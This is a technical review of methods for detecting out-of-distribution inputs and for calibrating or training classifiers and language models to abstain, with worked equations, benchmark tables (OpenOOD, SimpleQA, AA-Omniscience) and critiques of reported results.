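A team led by Se-Bum Paik at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) looks for a cause of overconfidence that exists before training. Random starting weights may be a fundamental source, according to NDTV's *AI Model Finally Learns To Say "I'm Not Sure"*, a news report on the team's 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The Korean newspaper report *‘세종대왕 맥북 사건’ 이런 황당 답변 없도록···카이스트가 개발한 새 AI 학습법* adds that untrained networks already give confident predictions for arbitrary inputs.

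Softmax can produce a high probability even from modest logits. A network that has learned nothing should give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, which requires equal logits, but random weights generally produce unequal ones. If one logit is 3 and the other nine are 0, the top probability is already 0.69.

The proposed remedy is to train the network briefly on random noise before training it on real data as usual. The noise training brings the network's confidence down to about the level of chance. If each noise image gets a random label, for example, the loss is lowest when the network predicts every class with equal probability, because the image contains no information about its label. The team reports that networks trained this way had confidence that better matched their accuracy and were less confident on unfamiliar data.

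The two news reports give no AUROC or FPR95, so the effect cannot be compared with that of other methods. It may also weaken once real training starts, because cross-entropy still favours larger logits. In outlier exposure, adding noisy copies of the training images did not help because the network learned to recognise the noise. The warm-up could avoid that problem, since the network sees no real images at that stage and so cannot learn to tell them from noise, but the low confidence must then last through many epochs of ordinary training.

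### A loss that compares images within a batch

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, propose a loss mainly for small training sets. Ordinary cross-entropy uses the probability of the label given the image. Generative classifiers model the probability of the image given the label, and they often need fewer examples. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

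The factor $p(x)$ does not depend on the network's weights, and the average prediction over a training batch can serve as an estimate of $p(y)$. Leaving out constants, the loss for a batch of $B$ images is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, and the network assigns each a 0.9 probability of being a cat. The ordinary loss on the cat is 0.105. The generative loss is $-\log(0.9/1.8)$, or 0.693, because the dog's probability of being a cat is as high as the cat's. If the network instead assigns the dog a probability of 0.1, both losses on the cat are 0.105.

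Assigning a high probability to the same class throughout the batch thus does not lower the new loss, but the logits can still grow. In the last example, larger logits would move the probabilities towards 1 and 0 and lower both losses towards zero. Zhan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on the data, the true class probabilities are the only minimum of the generative loss with unlimited data. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same minimum, so any advantage must come from how training proceeds with limited data.

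The following AUROCs are for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the entropy of the prediction as the detection score. They are averages and standard deviations over five random seeds:

| Loss | CIFAR-100 objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.2% ± 0.5 | 88.4% ± 3.4 |
| Brier loss | 86.8% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 0.5 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 87.2% ± 0.1 | 94.9% ± 1.3 |

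Both gains of generative cross-entropy over ordinary cross-entropy hold across seeds, with a p-value of about 0.01 for each under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different spreads. However, the gain on CIFAR-100 objects is only one point. On house numbers, generative cross-entropy leads the much older Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, by one point. That lead could easily be chance, with a p-value of about 0.17.

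Zhan and colleagues suggest that a confident prediction must stand out from the rest of the batch, which is difficult for an unfamiliar input. But that comparison happens only during training, when all the images are ID, and the network scores each input separately at test time. Zhan and colleagues also trained every network with MixUp and CutMix, whose use was associated with worse detection in the ResNet-50 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, so ordinary cross-entropy might have done better without them.

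### Cross-entropy against three other objectives

The evidence for these methods comes largely from the people who proposed them. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) did not propose a new loss in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained a ResNet-18 with each of four established objectives and tested it under the OpenOOD protocols, with five runs for each objective and dataset.

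Apart from cross-entropy, they used a triplet loss, a prototype loss and an average-precision loss. The triplet loss takes an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of a different class. With $D$ as the squared distance between features, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1\big)$$

so it reaches zero once the image from the other class is sufficiently further away. The prototype loss draws each image towards the centre of its class and also applies cross-entropy to the distances from all centres. The average-precision loss ranks the images in a batch by their score for each class and penalises cases where an image from another class ranks above a member.

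The table gives the average AUROC for near-OOD inputs, followed by that for far-OOD inputs:

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

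Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. It did best on both ImageNet-200 tests and on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, where it also practically tied for first on far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, however, it ranked third for near-OOD inputs and last for far-OOD inputs. The triplet loss led or nearly led on CIFAR-10 but fell well behind on ImageNet-200, where its accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows.

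These results are a reason not to assume that every loss that organises the features by class will improve detection. They do not contradict the results for LogitNorm or CIDER, because Genç and colleagues deliberately left out losses designed for OOD detection. The prototype loss resembles CIDER's compactness loss, but CIDER also has a dispersion loss that pushes the classes apart.

The detection score also varied with the objective. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training example. The average-precision networks used the entropy of the class probabilities, and the other two used either that entropy or the MSP, whichever did better on separate validation data. A different score might change the ranking, so Genç and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of objective-score pairs. Isolating the effect of the loss requires applying the same score to every network,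 as Ming and colleagues did when they compared Mahalanobis scores after ordinary training, SupCon and CIDER.

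## Training models to abstain

A detector sorts inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, but the system that runs it still needs a rule for what to do with each one. In the simplest case, the system either gives the model's answer or abstains, perhaps by passing the input to a person. Abstaining also makes sense for some familiar inputs, such as a photo so blurred that the cat in it could be a dog. Researchers call abstaining on difficult in-distribution (ID) inputs selective classification, and have mostly studied it separately from OOD detection.

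### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $c$ points. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With $c = 0$, the threshold is zero, so guessing always raises the expected score, as it does under accuracy.

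This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 work on the reject option analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. A classifier can apply the rule by putting a threshold on its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the same calculation as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. An operator can also set the threshold according to how many images staff can review. If they can review 10% of the images, the classifier can send them the 10% it is least confident about.

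The rule requires the classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. It will give all of those answers and lose points on average. For in-distribution inputs, an engineer can detect and correct this overconfidence with held-out images.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

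That correction does not help when a classifier of cats, dogs and horses is shown an airplane. If it gives the airplane a 0.987 probability of being a cat, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75, and would still answer if a wrong answer lost 70 points. Its true chance of being right is zero, but testing it on held-out images of cats, dogs and horses cannot reveal this.

The softmax probability estimates the chance that a label is right if the input is ID. Let $m(x)$ be the largest such probability, and let $r(x)$ be the chance that an input from the deployed system's stream is ID. An OOD input has no correct label, so the overall chance of being right is the product, and the rule becomes

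$$r(x)\,m(x) > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.75. A clear image of a cat with $r = 0.99$ and $m = 0.98$ has a product of 0.97, so the classifier should answer. A blurred image of a cat with $r = 0.99$ and $m = 0.5$ has a product of about 0.50, and an image of an airplane with $r = 0.02$ and $m = 0.987$ has a product of 0.02, so the classifier should abstain on both.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that $m(x)$ cannot replace $r(x)$ even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose the true probabilities of cat, dog, horse and airplane are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) for one picture and (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.91) for another. A perfect classifier trained without airplanes learns the probabilities of the other three classes, rescaled to sum to one. It gives both pictures a probability of one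 third for each of these classes, so no threshold on the MSP can separate them.

The MSP can even rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose two pictures have true probabilities (0.09, 0.005, 0.005, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). Rescaling the first three probabilities to sum to 1 gives top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 accepts the first picture, although "cat" has a 9% chance of being right, and rejects the second, for which "cat" has a 50% chance.

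### One rule for difficult and unfamiliar inputs

Accepting an OOD input may be worse than mislabelling a familiar one, so Narasimhan and colleagues penalize the two mistakes separately. The penalty is $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an OOD input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for mislabelling an accepted ID input. These constants also account for how common OOD inputs are in the stream.

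The best decision for each input follows from comparing its two expected costs. With $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the densities of ID and OOD inputs, rejecting costs $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and accepting costs

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-m(x)\big)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

Dividing both by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that the classifier should abstain when

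$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-m(x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, only the uncertainty about the label matters, which is Chow's rule. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, only the density ratio matters, which is pure OOD detection. For the following examples, $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$:

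| Input | $m(x)$ | Density ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.025 | answer |
| Blurred cat | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.265 | abstain |
| Airplane | 0.987 | 20 | 6.0 | abstain |
| Unusual, slightly unclear dog | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.225 | abstain |

The dog's label uncertainty contributes 0.075 and its density ratio 0.15. Neither would be enough for a rejection, but their sum is above 0.2.

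The rule needs two scores because the class probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. The density ratio compares the training data with everything else. An earlier method, SIRC, also combines two scores, but it multiplies them after rescaling. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule has a different form, so SIRC may be suboptimal.

Which detectors look good also depends on whether rejecting a difficult ID input can count as useful. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the MSP often gave misclassified ID images scores similar to those of OOD images, which lowered its AUROC. But a user who wants to avoid errors on both kinds of image would want both rejected.

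### Estimating the two scores

Narasimhan and colleagues' first method uses only ID data. It replaces $m(x)$ with the MSP and the inverse density ratio with an existing detection score. The rule adds the detection score to another quantity, so the score must have a suitable scale as well as rank inputs well.

Their second method learns the density ratio from a stream of unlabelled deployment inputs, like the methods that collect outliers from such a stream. A classifier learns the ID labels as usual, while a second output learns to separate the labelled data from the stream. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is ID, the second output estimates

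$$\frac{p_{\text{stream}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

For inputs that are certainly ID, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is zero and the expression equals $\pi$. A small set of such inputs therefore gives an estimate of $\pi$, which can be used to calculate the density ratio. For example, if $\pi = 0.9$ and the expression is 2.9 for an airplane, its density ratio is $(2.9 - 0.9)/0.1 = 20$.

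Narasimhan and colleagues tested the methods with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a test set that was half OOD. They varied the share of rejected inputs and measured the average cost of errors among the accepted ones, with an accepted OOD input costing three times as much as a misclassified ID input. The figures are areas under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Methods that needed outliers trained on a general collection of images:

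| Method | House numbers | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| Energy score | 0.285 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.259 |
| SIRC | 0.295 | 0.330 | 0.325 |
| Combined rule, ID data only | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Combined rule, learned from a stream | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 |

SIRC and the combined rule without outliers both used detection scores based on feature size here, so the difference between them comes mainly from how they combine the scores. Learning from a stream did less well, probably because its outliers differed from the test images. When the outliers came from the same source as the test images, the learned version was the best method on five of seven OOD datasets, although only 10% of the stream was OOD.

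A poor detection score can make the combined rule worse than a rule that ignores OOD inputs, such as the MSP. With ImageNet as the ID data, the combined rule did worse than the MSP on all eight OOD datasets when it used a detection score based on feature size, but better on five of the eight when it used a different score. The rule has the right form, but its usefulness depends on estimating the density ratio well, and estimating that ratio is as hard as OOD detection itself.

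### Abstention as an output

A network can also learn the decision directly, with "reject" as an extra output. In the outlier methods described earlier, only outliers had the extra label. Narasimhan and colleagues also train the reject output on every ID input, with weight $1 - c_{\text{in}}$, alongside the ordinary loss for the correct class. They train it on outliers with weight $c_{\text{out}}$.

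With unlimited data, a perfectly flexible network would give each class a probability proportional to its true probability, and give "reject" one proportional to

$$1 - c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Suppose that $c_{\text{in}} = 0.25$ and the density ratio is close to zero for familiar images. "Reject" then has a weight of 0.75 on each of them. This is less than the weight of "cat" on a clear picture of a cat, which is 0.98, but more than its weight on a blurred one, which is 0.5. A system that chooses the largest output therefore applies the threshold of 0.75 without a separate rule. For an airplane with a large density ratio, "reject" has a larger weight than any class. This again depends on training with outliers that represent the airplanes the system will receive.

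### Unfamiliar texts, tasks and facts

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it is clear which objects are missing from it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) explains why OOD detection is harder for large language models, which learn from an enormous range of text. Developers often keep the training data secret, text outside such broad data is hard to find, and training takes place in several phases, so it is unclear which distribution counts as ID.

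An input can also be unfamiliar because of its type of text, its task or the fact it asks about. A recipe is an unfamiliar type of text for a model trained to summarise news. Asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier uses ordinary words but may set an unfamiliar task. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, this question may be rare in the training data, and some models may answer it wrongly for that reason. A question about an obscure person's birthday has a familiar form and task, but the model may never have seen the date.

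A method that handles one of these cases may fail on another. A detector that flags unfamiliar text will probably accept the birthday question, because the training data contain many sentences like it. It may flag the recipe even if the model could summarise it well.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Li and colleagues tested whether a text classifier's uncertainty can be used to detect inputs from an unfamiliar source. They used BART, a language model, trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model classified 96.3% of ID test examples correctly. The OOD inputs came from SNLI, which consists of sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia.

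At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, four scores, including the MSP and the energy score, accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the SNLI inputs. A random score would accept 95%. For QNLI, the paper's text gives a rate above 92%, but its detailed results range from 82.6% to 88.4%. The claim that the scores accepted over 90% of inputs holds for SNLI but is doubtful for QNLI.

In these results, uncertainty about the label was nearly useless for recognising the source, but BART's answers may still have been right. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its captions are closer to a covariate shift than to a new class. Someone might be happy for the detector to accept captions if they want correct answers on them.

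Hofmann and colleagues look instead at the features of the text. A language model computes a feature vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An earlier method averages these vectors over the text and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the average, but averaging can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the earlier method can't distinguish the unfamiliar text from the familiar ones.

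Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction $w$, it measures each token vector $z_s$ along $w$ and gives more weight to tokens with larger values:

$$a_w(Z) = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w^\top z_t}}\; w^\top z_s$$

The detector compares this value with the same quantity computed over all the training tokens, and sums the squared differences over several directions. In the example, with $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the familiar text has values of 2 and −2 along $w$, and their weighted average is 1.93. The weighted average over the training data is also 1.93, so the squared difference is zero. The unfamiliar text has a weighted average of zero, so its squared difference is about 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally and the method can reduce to the Mahalanobis distance.

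Training adjusts only the directions, not the language model, to make the differences small on ID text. Another loss term favors longer direction vectors, because otherwise they could all shrink to zero and every text would appear to be ID. AP-OOD can also train on auxiliary outliers, learning to make the differences large for them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The table gives the FPR95 for detectors that used the features of the input text and no outliers:

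| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Casual dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, plain average | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Existing detectors already recognised dialogues and Reddit posts almost perfectly, so most of the improvement was on news from other publishers. Detecting such news is useful because summarisers can fail on it. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

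The results for English-to-French translation were much weaker. AP-OOD's best average FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, a score based on how improbable the output is under the model. On passages from the Koran, the entropy of the model's predictions had an FPR95 of 55.0%, compared with 80.5% for AP-OOD with output features. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that prediction-based scores do better in translation because the source text allows fewer valid outputs. In summarisation, next-word predictions can be uncertain simply because many good summaries exist.

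These models are far smaller and more specialised than current chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a small general language model, but left large ones to future work. They add that success on particular datasets may not indicate how well a detector handles the many untested kinds of text.

### Facts the model has not learned

A language model can get a familiar kind of question wrong because it lacks the relevant fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which a model was asked three times for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, but gave three different wrong dates. The paper partly explains such errors with a result about facts that appear only once in the training data.

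The share of items that appear exactly once in a random sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday is missing from the data. A model that imitates the training text will state birthdays for these people too, and nearly always get them wrong.

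The paper proves a lower bound for a model that has only learned to imitate text. With $s$ for the share of facts seen once and $N$ for the number of training examples, the error rate for birthdays is, with a probability of at least 99%, at least

$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from a simple form of calibration. With $s = 0.2$ and 100 million examples, the bound is about $0.18 - \delta$. Training with cross-entropy tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

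The theorem assumes random facts with no pattern to learn, so it has little bearing on other errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but a related model that reasons step by step counted correctly. The paper therefore attributes this error mainly to a poor model. It treats unusual prompts, such as the question about feathers and lead, as a separate cause of errors.

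A model can also avoid the bound by abstaining, which makes $\delta$ large. A model that looked up answers in a fixed set and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no such errors. The bound therefore explains why imitating text produces false statements, but it does not make them inevitable after further training.

### Tests that penalise errors

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but developers also want it to do well on standard tests. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because it gives no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

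The paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This reverses Chow's rule by calculating the penalty from the desired threshold. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

A model needs to be told the target because the best behaviour depends on it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model should give it when the target is 0.5 and abstain when the target is 0.75. If the model isn't told the target, no single policy is best for both targets unless the model is always right.

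OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The first three rows are the published figures, and the rest follow from them:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct when it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
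| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered too often, because it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

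The questions and the grading are imperfect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, which is more than the difference in accuracy. The comparison also involves two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of training to abstain. It also doesn't show how many refusals were needless among the 52% of questions the model refused. To measure that, a tester would have to make the model answer those questions and count how many it got right.

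### Rewards for abstention and calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can penalize errors. The model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses separate rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions.

Suppose that a model answers a question with probability $a$ and otherwise abstains, and that its answer has a chance $p$ of being right. With the same points as before, its expected reward is

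$$a\,\big[p - c\,(1-p)\big]$$

Training raises $a$ if the expression in brackets is positive and lowers $a$ if it is negative, so it pushes the model towards Chow's threshold. With $c = 0$, the expression is $p$, and training encourages an answer even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

A penalty can also teach a model to abstain too often. Suppose the model is right on 30% of the training questions but cannot yet tell which ones. With a penalty of $c = 1$ for each wrong answer, answering everything earns an average of −0.4, so training favours abstaining on everything, including the questions the model could have answered. The model then produces few answers to learn from. With $c = 0.25$, answering everything would earn an average of 0.125, so a smaller penalty early in training could avoid this.

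*Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025, keeps the answer and asks for a confidence $q$ alongside it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that result. Its expected value is

$$p - \big[p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\big]$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the best confidence to report is the true chance $p$. For $p = 0.4$, reporting 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.16, while reporting 0.95 gives about −0.14. With the best $q$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A user can then choose a confidence threshold based on how serious an error would be, without retraining the model.

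Not every penalty on miscalibrated confidence has this property. If the logarithmic loss replaced the squared difference, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of at most about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would receive 0, so training could favour wrong answers.

These calculations apply to the questions used in training. On an unfamiliar task, the grader gives no rewards, so the model's confidence is again a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. This confidence may carry over if the model relies on general signs that an answer is uncertain, but may fail if the model has only learned which topics in the training set tend to earn a penalty. A test of transfer therefore needs tasks left out of training, and should count needless refusals as well as errors.

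Partial knowledge can be harder for a model to handle than complete ignorance. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, but a model with some knowledge has to work out how reliable its answer is.

The type of reward may also affect how well calibrated a model remains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This suggests that a model's probabilities can carry useful information about uncertainty before it learns to follow instructions, and that later training can damage this information.

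### How current models score

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. A model therefore does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100. The questions test factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering, so a high score does not show that a model would abstain on an unfamiliar type of text or task.

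Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in the paper, with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. At one point between these results, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third on the penalised score, with 20. The difference implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

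Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removes questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published scores and rates imply approximately the following results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
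|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors. Gemini's lead grows from 8 points to more than 40 if the penalty for an error is 3 points. That calculation assumes that both models would give the same answers under the higher penalty, although a model told about the penalty might abstain more often.

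Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside the share of questions the model answers correctly.

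## How detectors perform in benchmarks and in use

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods and chose the network, settings and test images. A shared benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but its datasets can contain errors large enough to reverse a result. Tests on practical tasks are less common, and a high AUROC on them is not enough for a safety engineer.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

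Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because earlier papers used so many different combinations of datasets that their results were hard to compare. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 200 ImageNet classes and all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data. Each benchmark has several near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and the main results are the average AUROC for each group.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD images are 49,000 pictures from 980 other classes of ImageNet-21k and 5,879 pictures from NINCO, which researchers checked by hand. The far-OOD images show textures, plants and animals, and a wide range of other subjects from OpenImages.

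Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the level at which to clip activations. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for choosing these settings. Neither these images nor the training outliers share classes with the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers did share classes with the test images, so a network trained with outliers could learn to recognise the test classes.

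In several influential papers, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, researchers used test images to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues reported a large gain on house numbers from altering the inputs and combining several layers. In OpenOOD, the version of their method that combines layers averaged a far-OOD AUROC of 73.9% for CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for the basic Mahalanobis score. The networks and most of the test sets differ, so the choice of settings may not fully explain why the version that combines layers did worse in OpenOOD. But tuning on the test images gives a detector an advantage it will not have in use.

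### Small images and ImageNet

The following AUROCs are from the OpenOOD v1.5 paper and date from 2023. LogitNorm and CIDER change the training, while the other methods are post-hoc:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
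| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |

No method was best on every benchmark. ASH was the worst of these seven on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The ImageNet results come from a larger network (a ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-18), but that is not the main reason ASH did better, since it still reached 93.9% on far-OOD inputs with a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

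On ImageNet, detectors have improved mostly on far-OOD inputs. Compared with the MSP, ASH improved the far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points and the near-OOD AUROC by only 2.2. When ASH ranked an in-distribution input against an OOD one, it was wrong for about one pair in 23 if the OOD input was far-OOD, but for more than one in five if it was near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors that improve on one group usually improve on the other. Nearest-neighbour distances were an exception, scoring five points higher than the MSP on far-OOD inputs and five points lower on near-OOD inputs.

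Methods that change the training did well on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm beat every post-hoc detector on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Their advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. VOS, which trains with generated outliers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.9%, while using the largest logit of an ordinary network as the score gave 81.1%. On ImageNet, post-hoc detectors on a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had the best results for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

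That comparison may underrate the training methods. When no network already trained with a method was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network for 30 epochs instead of training one from scratch. They also lacked the computing power to train VOS and NPOS on ImageNet. They could train NPOS on 200 ImageNet classes, where its far-OOD AUROC was 94.5%, slightly above that of ASH.

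A change in training can also help a post-hoc detector. AugMix, which varies the training images without changing their labels, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the paper. It raised the AUROC of the MSP by only 1.5 points. The effect depends on the training recipe, as in the ResNet-50 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues. RegMixup, which trains on blended images, improved accuracy on a 200-class subset of ImageNet but lowered the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%.

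OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a leaderboard for each benchmark and accepts new results. The figures above compare methods as of 2023, so later methods may have beaten them.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

The standard benchmarks take their ID test images from the same source as the training images. In use, a camera can get dirty or the light can change. OpenOOD therefore has two more benchmarks, called full-spectrum, which add covariate-shifted images to the ID test images. For ImageNet, the added images are corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A good detector should accept all of them and still flag images of new classes.

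The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before choosing one, lost the least but started lower, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. These detectors responded to changes in appearance as well as to new classes. A threshold that flags 5% of clean ID images may therefore flag many more once conditions change.

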